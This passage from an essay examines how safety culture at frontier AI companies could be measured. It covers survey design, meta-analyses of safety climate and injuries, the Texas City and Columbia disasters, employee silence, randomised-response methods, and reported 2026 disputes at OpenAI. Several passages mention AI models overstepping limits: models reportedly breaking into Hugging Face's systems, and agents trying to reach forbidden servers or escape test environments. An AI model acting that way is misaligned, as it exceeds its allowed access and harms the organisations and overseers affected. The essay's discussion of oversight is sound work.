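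Manheim adds that AI companies inherited their habits from academia and start-ups, which had little reason to develop a safety culture. Academic researchers seldom considered the risks of their work and valued publishing openly, and start-ups valued speed. In his view, AI companies don't put safety before profit as airlines do, or hire people because they care about safety. Cultures are hard to change once formed, so he thinks it is urgent to find substitutes for routine, such as analysing future risks, having companies attack their own systems and bringing in auditors.

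Some of this is less true than it was, because AI companies have had a real incident to design drills around since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. But people still disagree about the risks, which makes questionnaire items from the nuclear industry hard to reuse. A nuclear power station worker who rates "I have no concerns reporting safety issues" has a fairly clear idea of what a safety issue is. At an AI company, "safety" would be as ambiguous as it was in the 2019 survey of AI researchers, and could mean anything from offensive chatbot answers to human extinction. Items for AI companies therefore need to name particular events.

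### A draft for a frontier developer

The items below are illustrations, one for each NISCI dimension. Nobody has tested them.

| Dimension | Illustrative item | What an assessor could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leadership | When a dangerous test result threatens a launch date, senior leaders give us time to investigate it. | Release dates before and after such results |
| Line management | My manager would accept a late evaluation if I needed to rerun a doubtful test. | Requests for more time, and the replies |
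| Immersion | The safety review before a release feels like a form to fill in. (reversed) | Whether reviews have changed any release |
| Accountability | People here can skip a required safety test if the launch goes well. (reversed) | Missed tests and what followed |
| Challenge | When a model passes a dangerous-capability test, someone on my team asks what the test could have missed. | Test logs, for checks made after a pass |
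| Reporting | If I reported that a released model was more dangerous than we had said, someone with the power to restrict it would act. | Past reports and the decisions they led to |

The challenge item is about the team so that people aren't tempted to praise themselves. It is also the item most likely to distinguish A from B, since B's staff stopped after running through their prompts once and finding no problems.

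Even these items would probably fail a think-aloud test at first. "Launch" could mean a public release or the day the company's own engineers start using a model. Some staff will never have seen a dangerous test result and will guess what senior leaders would do. An assessor would need to offer "I don't know" as an answer and report how many people chose it. If most evaluators at a company can't say how leaders treat dangerous results, that is a problem the average score wouldn't show.

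Nobody appears to have published a validated safety culture questionnaire for AI developers. ONR is willing to let other industries use NISCI for non-commercial purposes, but Shaw (2023), in *Development of a safety culture model and measure*, warns that an adapted version may be inaccurate unless researchers test it in its new setting. For AI companies, testing would mean repeating the interviews, the think-aloud sessions and both surveys. The Manchester team needed more than four thousand responses, so several frontier developers would probably have to take part together, and each would have to accept that the results might make it look worse than its competitors.

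Comparing the companies would be harder still. There are so few frontier developers that an industry average would mean little, and a "bottom quartile" might consist of one company. Britain also had 67 inspectors who knew the nuclear organisations well enough to rate them independently of their staff, whereas only a handful of outsiders have worked inside a frontier developer, mostly for a few days or weeks. If one developer scored 4.1 and another 3.6, hardly anyone outside them would know enough to say whether the difference was real.

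## Whether safety culture scores predict accidents

If a company that scores 4.1 has a better safety culture than one that scores 3.6, it should have fewer accidents afterwards. A score that forecasts later outcomes has predictive validity. To test for this, researchers have to collect the scores before the accidents happen, because staff who have just been through an accident answer differently. They need accident figures from someone other than the staff who filled in the questionnaire, since loyal staff may make their employer look good in both. They also have to control for other causes of accidents, such as the capability of a company's models, because more can go wrong with more capable models whatever the safety culture.

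Nobody appears to have tested whether safety culture scores predict accidents at AI companies, so the evidence comes from factories, hospitals, oil platforms and nuclear plants. That evidence came slowly. Cooper and Phillips (2004) wrote in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* that researchers had struggled for 25 years to show an actual link between safety climate and safety performance.

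### Injuries at work

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled the studies available at the time. Across 27 samples of individual workers, safety climate had a correlation of −0.14 with accidents and injuries, which means that workers who rated the climate higher had slightly fewer. Across 13 samples that compared groups, such as work crews, the correlation was −0.39. A single worker can go years without an injury in a dangerous workplace, and a cheerful worker can give a careless employer high ratings. Averaging over a group reduces both distortions, so the larger correlation doesn't show that climate matters nearly three times as much to groups.

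The link between safety climate and injuries doesn't seem to come from workers flattering their employers. At the group level, climate correlated more strongly with injuries in official or medical records (−0.42) than with injuries workers reported themselves (−0.21), though only two samples used self-reports. A bigger problem is that most of the studies measured climate and injuries at the same time, often by asking about past injuries, so some crews may have given low scores because their members had been hurt.

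*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that recorded injuries after the survey from studies that recorded them before it.

| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals' climate scores and injuries, mostly at the same time | 27 | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups' climate scores and injuries, mostly at the same time | 13 | −0.39 |
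| Beus and colleagues | Groups' climate scores and later injuries | 11 | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups' injuries and later climate scores | 10 | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries and later climate scores of individuals | 32 | −0.16 |

Injuries predicted safety climate (−0.29) at least as well as climate predicted injuries (−0.24). The difference is too small to matter, and an earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite, though it mixed individuals with groups. Climate and injuries probably influence each other, so a low score may reflect past accidents as well as predict future ones.

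A correlation of −0.24 is modest. If half of all crews had poor climate scores and half had many injuries, about 62% of the crews with poor scores would have many injuries, compared with 38% of the other crews. Beus and colleagues also estimate that the true correlation could range from −0.65 in some settings to 0.18 in others. At 0.18, crews with better scores would have slightly more injuries.

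Safety culture scores predicted injuries less strongly when researchers counted injuries over longer periods. The average period was about nine months. A survey from January may therefore be poor evidence about safety in December, especially at an AI company that has released two new models in between.

Some parts of the questionnaires predicted injuries much better than others. Workers' belief that management was committed to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and this result was fairly consistent across ten samples. Better scores for safety communication and safety procedures went with slightly *more* later injuries, but only four samples measured each, so this could easily be chance. Some questionnaires also asked how dangerous the job was. Roofing, for example, is dangerous even when the employer is careful, so including this question makes safety culture look like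 a better predictor of injuries than it is. An AI questionnaire that asked whether "our models could cause serious harm" would have the same flaw.

Official injury records are incomplete too. Beus and colleagues cite an audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries in the United States go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. If workers hide more injuries where the climate is bad, the link between climate and injuries is stronger than the one measured from official records. He et al. (2019), in *How Is Safety Climate Formed?*, call climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes, but they base that claim on these older meta-analyses. Their own meta-analysis examines what creates a good climate.

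### Nuclear plants

AI companies have more in common with nuclear plants than with building sites, because the worst accidents at AI companies and nuclear plants would harm people outside. An early report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, noted that evidence linking culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) looked for such evidence at nuclear plants in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. They surveyed staff at 63 of the 65 American nuclear sites in the summer of 2010, then compared each site's average score with eleven performance measures from 2010 and 2011.

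The eleven measures include unplanned reactor shutdowns, inspectors' findings, staff complaints to the regulator about safety, and injuries to workers, but not reactor accidents, which are too rare. The 2011 figures are the fairer test, because the survey came first. Sites with better scores tended to have fewer unplanned shutdowns in 2011 (a correlation of −0.27), fewer complaints (−0.36) and fewer chemical impurities in their systems (−0.45). Seven of the eleven correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would usually produce one or none. The correlation with injuries to workers, −0.25, was just short of significance.

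The results were less stable than this suggests, since only three measures had a significant correlation with the overall score in both years. It is also possible that bad plants simply stayed bad. Staff at a plant with many shutdowns in early 2010 may have given low scores because of them, and the plant may have gone on having shutdowns for the same mechanical reasons. To check, a researcher would calculate how well the survey score $S$ predicts later outcomes $O$ among plants with the same past performance $P$:

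$$r_{SO\cdot P} = \frac{r_{SO} - r_{SP}\,r_{PO}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SP}^2)(1-r_{PO}^2)}}$$

For shutdowns, $r_{SP}$ was −0.37 and $r_{SO}$ was −0.27. If a plant's shutdowns in one year had a correlation of 0.2 with its shutdowns in the next, the survey's correlation with the next year's shutdowns would still be −0.22 after controlling for the earlier year's. If the year-to-year correlation were 0.5, it would fall to −0.11, and an assessor who already had last year's shutdown figures would learn little from surveying the staff.

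Morrow and colleagues also combined the nine topics in their survey, which together accounted for 48% of the variation in complaints in 2011. But nine topics can fit data from 63 plants fairly well by chance. A standard adjustment for this lowers the figure for complaints to 39%. The adjusted figure for each of the other six measures based on the regulator's data is 6% or less.

The most useful topic was "questioning attitude", which covers whether staff look for and report conditions that could affect safety. Sites with low scores on it had more complaints in both years and more injuries to workers in 2011. This is encouraging for anyone trying to compare companies. The least useful topic was personal responsibility. Almost everyone strongly agreed with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", so the answers hardly distinguished one plant from another.

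### Hospitals and cockpits

In hospitals, errors are hard to count. The National Academies cite research by Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who found fewer reported medication errors in hospital units that front-line staff rated highly on practices such as paying attention to small failures. The study didn't count unreported errors. In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson found higher recorded error rates in hospital units with better leadership, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit mistakes. A hospital that improves its culture may therefore record more errors even if its staff don't make more.

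Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin followed groups of hospital staff for five years and looked at accidents to the staff themselves. As Morrow and colleagues describe the results, a better climate made staff more motivated to work safely, which led to safer behaviour, which in turn predicted fewer accidents the following year. Climate on its own did not predict accidents. That isn't strong evidence against a link, because a correlation as small as −0.24 would usually go undetected in a study of 33 groups.

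Aviation avoids the reporting problem by putting trained observers in the cockpit. According to the National Academies, pilots who believed that their airline was committed to safety made fewer errors on observed flights. An AI company could similarly have outsiders count skipped checks in its test logs, rather than rely on testers to report them.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that had been shut for maintenance. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

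The refinery's record on everyday injuries had been improving. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates at its American refineries for a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. A company can reduce injuries by making people wear gloves and hold handrails, but these measures don't stop a tower from overflowing. Flammable vapour had escaped from the same stack at least eight times since 1994, which was better evidence of the risk. An injury count would have missed these releases, none of which had killed anyone.

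This limits what the meta-analyses can show. As the National Academies point out, research on whether safety culture predicts accidents has concentrated on personal safety, such as days off work after an injury, rather than on preventing major accidents. The nuclear study comes closer, but unplanned shutdowns are still much less serious than a meltdown. An AI company could make the Texas City mistake by using the number of offensive chatbot answers to measure safety. It might halve that number in a year through better filtering and still not know whether its agents could break out of a test environment.

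### Columbia and hindsight

When accidents are too rare to study with correlations, investigators can work backwards from one that has happened. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. The investigation board read emails and meeting records, interviewed staff, and traced how NASA had handled foam strikes over the life of the shuttle programme. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, all of which had landed, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers ended the effort to get them. The board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

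A reconstruction like this can show how culture contributed to an accident, which a correlation can't. This one identified the request, the people who turned it down and the beliefs that made refusal seem reasonable. But the investigators already knew which piece of foam mattered. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those people judged that outcome much more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. They also thought the details that pointed toward it were more relevant. Someone who reads NASA's emails after the accident will likewise find it hard not to see each mention of foam as a clear warning.

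Inquiries also lack a comparison group. Suppose an equally thorough search of emails would find ignored warnings at 90% of organisations that had suffered a disaster and 80% of those that hadn't. Finding ignored warnings would then raise the odds of disaster by a factor of only 1.125. Nobody knows the second percentage, because nobody spends eight months investigating an organisation where nothing went wrong. Before Columbia, NASA had flown 87 shuttle missions in a row without losing a crew. If its culture was poor throughout, an assessor who correctly said so before each launch would have seemed wrong 87 times.

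An assessor could reduce hindsight bias when studying an AI company by giving colleagues the meeting records from ten of its model launches without saying which ones led to a serious incident. The colleagues would then rate how well the company handled warnings before each launch. If they did not rate the launches that led to incidents worse than the others, the company's later account of its culture would deserve less trust.

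### The nine-company problem

Suppose that nine frontier developers agree to take the same safety culture survey and to report all serious incidents over the next year. With $n$ companies, a correlation is significant at the usual 5% level only if

$$|r| > \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+n-2}}$$

where $t$ comes from a standard table and is 2.365 for nine companies. The correlation has to exceed 0.67. For the 63 nuclear sites the threshold was about 0.25. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, which Morrow and colleagues describe, faced a threshold of 0.55, and its correlations pointed in the expected direction without reaching significance.

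If the true correlation between AI companies' scores and their later incidents were −0.24, a study of nine companies would have roughly a 9% chance of a significant result. Any significant negative correlation it found would be nearly three times the true size or larger. A reliable test would need more than 130 companies. If the nine companies produced a correlation of −0.24, the data would be compatible with true correlations from about −0.78 to 0.50.

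It is even harder to test whether the scores predict catastrophes. If one of the nine companies suffered a catastrophe and it was the company with the lowest score, the survey would have done as well as it could, but the chance of this happening by luck is one in nine, or 11%. Two catastrophes, at the two lowest-scoring companies, would be statistically significant, since the chance of that is one in 36, or about 3%.

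Studying teams instead of whole companies would give more observations. Nine companies with twenty teams each would provide 180 scores, and Christian and colleagues found about the same correlation with injuries for work groups (−0.38) as for whole organisations (−0.39). But teams in one company share a chief executive, a release process and often the same incidents. If half of the variation in both scores and incidents were between companies, the 180 teams would give only about as much information as 31 independent teams. Comparing teams within a company also can't show the effect of conditions they share. For example, if neither of two teams can delay a launch, comparing them may show whether careful testing matters, but not how being unable to delay a launch affects accidents.

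Near misses and minor injuries are much more common than disasters, so it is easier to test whether scores predict them. The psychologist Dov Zohar tested his climate questionnaire in 53 work groups over five months and found that it predicted minor injuries. An AI company might count each time an agent tries to reach a server that it shouldn't, but the count depends on how hard the company looks. If company A has ten such events and detects 80% of them, it reports eight. If company B has twenty and detects 20%, it reports four and seems twice as safe. An assessor could estimate what share each company catches by staging some attempts. Even an accurate count may measure the wrong thing, as injury counts did at Texas City.

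The assessor could also repeat the survey every three months, which would yield 108 scores from nine companies in three years. She could then test whether a company has more incidents after its own score falls, which would control for anything about the company that stays the same. But a company's March and June scores are not independent, and an incident in April would lower the June score. Staff may also tire of the questions, or learn what their managers do with the answers.

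### Warning sign or pass mark

Defenders of culture surveys can point out that scores have modestly predicted outcomes in several industries, including one where many of the outcomes came from the regulator's data. Sceptics can reply that none of these studies predicted a catastrophe. The two positions are compatible because they support different uses of the same score.

Suppose that 2% of companies will have a severe accident in the coming year, and that a survey flags half of those companies and 30% of the rest. These invented rates give the survey a modest ability to predict accidents. The chance of an accident is 3.3% at a flagged company and 1.4% at an unflagged one. A regulator with time to inspect only a few companies should start with the flagged ones, since their risk is more than twice as high. But half of the severe accidents would still happen at unflagged companies. A regulator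 who let unflagged companies skip a containment test because of their survey results would be accepting most of the original 2% risk.

Mistakes in the two uses also have very different consequences. A low score that is a false alarm wastes a few weeks of inspectors' time, while a falsely reassuring high score may let a dangerous model go out without the test that would have stopped it. Nobody knows where to set a pass mark, either. Morrow and colleagues note that there is no established threshold between healthy and unhealthy safety cultures, and that organisations with quite different cultures may be equally safe.

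In late 2004 the manager of the Texas City refinery had consultants survey more than a thousand of its workers. Their report, finished in January 2005, described an exceptional degree of fear of a catastrophe, and an explosion followed two months later. This is one striking success for such surveys, but nobody has counted the refineries where workers were just as afraid and nothing exploded. However well such surveys predict accidents, managers should have asked the workers what they were afraid of and then inspected the equipment.

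## Silence and dissent: measuring what staff do not say openly

The workers at Texas City told the consultants that they were afraid. Staff at an AI company might be just as worried and still agree with every reassuring statement in a questionnaire, because they think they could lose their jobs for answering honestly or because they doubt that anyone would act on their concerns. Researchers call it employee silence when someone keeps a concern they consider important from the people who could deal with it.

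In 2003 Linn Van Dyne, Soon Ang and Isabel Botero classified employees' silence by motive. Some people keep quiet out of fear, some because they have given up hope of changing anything, and some to protect a colleague or a company secret. The motive matters because a promise not to punish anyone addresses only the first of these.

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes, ask awkward questions and raise problems without suffering for it. Amy Edmondson of Harvard published the standard scale in 1999, after testing it on 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer. Respondents rate seven statements, including "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you" (reverse-scored) and "It is safe to take a risk on this team". Teams with higher scores were more likely to discuss their errors and ask for feedback.

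An assessor would need to adapt the scale for an AI company. An engineer might agree that it is safe to take a risk, meaning that her manager lets the team skip tests. The statements are also only about the team, and a tester can trust her colleagues completely but fear the company's lawyers. Separate questions about the team, the executives and outside evaluators would show which of them she is not candid with.

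### When more reported errors are a good sign

Edmondson came to the idea through her 1996 hospital study, in which the better-led units had, to her surprise, recorded more errors. To check whether nurses in those units were simply more willing to admit mistakes, she had a research assistant, who knew neither the error figures nor the survey results, visit all eight units and judge how openly people talked. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors. The sample was small and the true number of errors was unknown, but greater openness is a plausible explanation for the higher counts.

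It creates a problem for anyone who counts concerns. Suppose that A's staff raise 30 problems with a model in three months and B's staff raise six. B may have a safer model or more frightened staff, and the two numbers can't settle which. An assessor needs a second indicator, the share of independently discovered problems that staff had already raised. She could have an outside reviewer search the same logs without seeing the staff's reports, then compare the two lists. If staff reported $R$ problems, the reviewer found $F$, and $M$ problems appear on both lists, the estimated total is

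$$\hat{N} = \frac{R \times F}{M}$$

Biologists use the same formula to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose the reviewer finds ten problems at each company. Staff at A had already reported eight of the ten, so the estimate for A is about 38 problems in all. Staff at B had reported only one of the ten, so the estimate for B is about 60.

These totals are rough because they are based on only ten problems. B's reporting rate could be as high as 45%, which would put its total at about 13. B's staff fairly clearly report a smaller share of their problems, but the evidence that B has more problems is much weaker. The estimates will also be too low if some problems are too subtle for either the staff or the reviewer to notice.

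The reviewer would then have to ask B's staff, in confidence, whether they had noticed the nine problems they didn't report. If they hadn't, B needs better testing, but if they had, B's problem is that staff don't speak up about what they notice.

### A resignation and three dismissals

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped to draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

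Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He also argues that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He thinks new rules won't be enough because the problem is cultural.

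According to People Matters, a news site about work, OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. This doesn't contradict Robinson, because a company that pauses after each failure is still working by trial and error. An assessor could look for pauses that began before anything had gone wrong, which would count against his argument.

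As the person responsible for the safety reports, Robinson was well placed to see how much care went into each launch. But he is only one witness, and colleagues who disagree with him have little reason to write essays saying so. He thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but found that next to impossible because everything moved so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Whoever is right about the culture, a survey that measures only fear would miss people who stay quiet because they have no time to argue.

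California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later made a similar accusation when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. He called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports. No court has tested the claim. OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI lab has identified the same kind of problem. If the spokesman is right, either all the labs have similar cultures or culture explains less than Bonta thinks.

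Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its models' internal designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had contracted for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to him. A week later, OpenAI dismissed them in simultaneous meetings.

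OpenAI says the employees it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once and in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A research leader told staff in a memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say OpenAI never put its reasons in writing. Korbak, the company's technical contact for METR's investigation, says he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the reason she heard was her repeated access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal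 that the access itself wasn't the problem. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Any company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its designs, but it could also use that rule as an excuse to get rid of critics. Counting how many of the people OpenAI has fired for leaking were safety researchers doesn't help much either. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most staff do, so they would be fired more often under a rule on outside contact even if the company enforced it evenly. Korbak says that disappearing messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. An assessor with access to personnel records could check whether people in other departments had discussed work in the same way and received only a warning, which would make the researchers' account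 more likely.

In studying silence, what staff believe about the dismissals matters more than the real reason, because they will act on what they believe. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand and he is hardly neutral, but an assessor could check it by repeating a confidential survey question from before the dismissals, if OpenAI asked one.

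What staff say in public is a poor substitute for such a survey. Zvi Mowshowitz records in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak, before he lost his job, posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy that he was allowed to say so. An assessor who read that post at the time would reasonably have taken it as a sign of openness. A few weeks later, after his dismissal, it probably reassured few of his colleagues, whatever the reason he was dismissed.

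In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked the company to keep working with outside auditors, to keep its models' reasoning visible to people, and to set out clearly how staff may deal with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so even if it disagreed. Its reply is therefore no evidence that it agreed. Written rules on outside contact would be better evidence, because staff could see whether the company followed them.

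### What insiders tell surveys

AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, and Coventry University are running an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate the concerns they raise. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.

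That should reassure nervous respondents, but it also makes impostors harder to exclude. AIWI tries to exclude them by controlling recruitment, asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and looking for odd patterns in how people complete the form. It says on the same web page that it collects no metadata and that it monitors metadata on survey completion. These may be two different kinds of data, but the apparent contradiction could deter a researcher who has just watched security officers examine a colleague's phone.

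In a survey by AIWI, none of the frontier lab employees who answered were confident that anyone would understand their concerns or act on them. How much this shows depends on how many people answered and why. If only ten had answered, the true share of employees without that confidence could plausibly be about 70%, even if AIWI had picked those ten at random. People who answer a whistleblowing organisation's survey are also probably less confident in their employers than their colleagues are.

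In a survey of AI workers by the communications firm Movchan Agency, reported in October 2026, 82% said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted and 40% cited fear of losing equity, according to Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*.

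"AI workers" could mean evaluators at OpenAI or people who write prompts for a bank. Applying the 82% to frontier developers would require knowing how many respondents work at them, how the agency found respondents, and how many people it invited. A large sample wouldn't correct for an unrepresentative contact list. The number could still be accurate, but the agency gains publicity from a striking result, which is a reason to ask for the full method before repeating it.

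The wording would be a problem even with a perfect sample. Someone who once kept quiet about an exaggerated accuracy claim in a sales presentation counts the same as someone who hid evidence that a model could help to build a weapon. The question also measures how many people have stayed silent, while an assessor would rather know how many concerns went unraised. If ten testers each notice ten problems and each raises nine of them, 100% have stayed silent at some point, but the company has heard about 90% of the problems they noticed.

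High figures aren't unique to AI either. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in ordinary industries, and 85% remembered at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Questions about the present give lower figures. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey by Writer, which sells AI software to companies, in which three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally. The respondents were users of AI at work rather than its developers.

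The agency's survey also found that 72% of respondents would personally support some form of pause in AI capability. In the summer of 2026, an open letter called for a slower pace of AI development. Wang, who signed it with 1,385 others, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier labs. The two figures probably come from different groups of people, so the gap between them may only mean that the agency surveyed a different kind of worker. If they came from the same people, the gap would suggest that many supporters keep their views to themselves.

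The 82% figure supports only the conclusion that many people who work with AI can remember holding back a concern at least once. An assessor would learn more by asking each tester whether she noticed a safety problem in the past three months, whom she told, and what happened next.

### Hiding the answer behind a die

Some staff won't say honestly whether they have kept quiet about a safety concern if they think anyone can trace the answer to them. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a method that uses chance to hide individual answers. In a common version, each respondent rolls a die in private. If it shows 1 she must say yes, if it shows 6 she must say no, and otherwise she tells the truth. A manager who sees that she answered yes can't be certain she has kept quiet about a concern, because she may have rolled a 1.

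The assessor knows roughly how many answers the die forced, so she can correct for them. If $\lambda$ is the share of people who say yes and $\pi$ is the share who have really kept quiet, then

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{6} + \frac{2}{3}\pi \quad\text{and so}\quad \hat{\pi} = \frac{\lambda - 1/6}{2/3}$$

If 90 of 200 people say yes, $\lambda$ is 0.45 and the estimate is 42.5%. The margin of error is

$$\frac{1.96}{2/3}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n}}$$

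which comes to about 10 percentage points. A direct question would have a margin of about 7 points if everyone answered honestly, so the die costs as much precision as losing more than half of the respondents.

With 40 respondents and the same share of yeses, the margin is about 23 points. The true figure could then be anywhere from 20% to 65%, so the assessor would learn very little. Even if those 40 are the whole team rather than a sample, the dice alone produce a margin of about 17 points.

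The method also gives respondents only limited protection. In the example, 79% of the people who say yes have really kept quiet, so a manager who saw a name next to a yes would usually be right to suspect that person. The assessor should therefore still leave names off the forms. She could improve the protection by letting the die determine more of the answers, but then she would need even more respondents.

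Some people won't follow the rules. A loyal employee who has never kept quiet about anything may refuse to say yes after rolling a 1. If a quarter of the people required to say yes said no instead, the estimate would fall from 42.5% to about 36%.

A list experiment estimates how many staff have kept quiet about a safety concern without asking anyone to admit it directly. The assessor randomly divides staff into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked last weekend" and "I changed teams this year". The other sees the same four plus "I kept quiet about a safety concern because raising it felt risky". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the groups average 1.60 and 2.02, the difference of 0.42 suggests that the extra statement is true of about 42% of staff.

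This method is easier to explain than dice but much less precise. With 100 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the margin of error is about 28 percentage points. Matching the precision of the 200 dice rolls would take more than 1,400 people. Anyone to whom all five statements apply also has to reveal that the sensitive one does, so the assessor should choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

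### Whether the methods make people more honest

In 2005, Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues looked at six studies in which researchers knew the true answers. On average, 38% of answers were still wrong under randomised response, compared with 49% under other methods.

Later tests of indirect questioning had mixed results. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion and compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions badly underestimated the vote against the measure, and both randomised response and a list experiment came closer. In Germany, Felix Wolter and Peter Preisendörfer questioned people they knew had criminal convictions. About 60% admitted a conviction under randomised response and about 58% when asked directly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

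A higher estimate from randomised response isn't always more accurate. Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann used a variant of the method to ask people whether they had ever received a donated organ. It produced an estimate of about 8%, when the true figure is close to zero. Some respondents had presumably misunderstood the instructions or answered carelessly. If the same thing happened at an AI company where hardly anyone had kept quiet about their concerns, the survey would make silence look much more common than it was.

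List experiments also usually remove only a small bias. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed three decades of them in 2020 and found that people's reluctance to answer direct questions honestly usually changed the result by less than ten points. Removing a bias of that size does not justify accepting a margin of error of 28 points.

The evidence closest to what an AI company needs comes from a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. Laura Boudreau and colleagues asked its workers by phone about harassment by their managers. For some workers, the survey software recorded a random share of "no" answers as "yes". Workers didn't have to roll a die or say anything false, and a manager with access to the data couldn't be sure any particular worker had complained. After correcting for the random answers, the researchers found a rate of physical harassment about four times the 1.5%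 found by direct questions. Removing information about workers' teams made no significant difference.

Like the AI staff, these workers depended on the people they were describing, but the subject was harassment, and nobody knew its true rate. Staff at an AI company would also want to know who wrote the software and whether it scrambles the answers before saving them. The assessor should publish the code, since many staff could read it.

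### Shares, contracts and small teams

Randomizing some answers protects a respondent from her manager, but she still stands to gain from a flattering result. Many staff at AI companies own shares in their employer, and a bad safety score could reduce their value. One answer among two thousand hardly affects the score, so few people would lie for that reason alone. The temptation would grow if managers reminded everyone before the survey what was at stake. AIWI tells respondents that it does not compare or rank companies, which removes this temptation but also makes its survey useless for comparing them.

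Equity can also keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign very broad agreements not to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The agreements would have covered criticism based on facts already public. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that spring, said he had given up his equity to speak freely. Before the agreements became known, an outsider who noticed how rarely former staff criticised OpenAI might have concluded that they had few complaints.

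Before raising a concern, staff will also think about who will read it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI's internal whistleblowing channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. When a law firm investigated the events behind the board's attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, employees reportedly had no way to give it information confidentially. An inquiry like that may find little simply because people were afraid to talk to the investigators.

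In a small team, repeating an anonymous survey can reveal one person's answer. Suppose ten testers give their manager an average rating of 3.9. One of them leaves, and three months later the other nine give an average of 4.2. If nobody else has changed their mind, the manager can work out that the person who left gave a 1. An assessor could prevent this by publishing results only for larger groups, or by waiting until several people have joined and left. For a team of seven it would be better to skip the numbers and send an interviewer from outside the company, who reports the problems without saying who mentioned them.

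### When the critics leave

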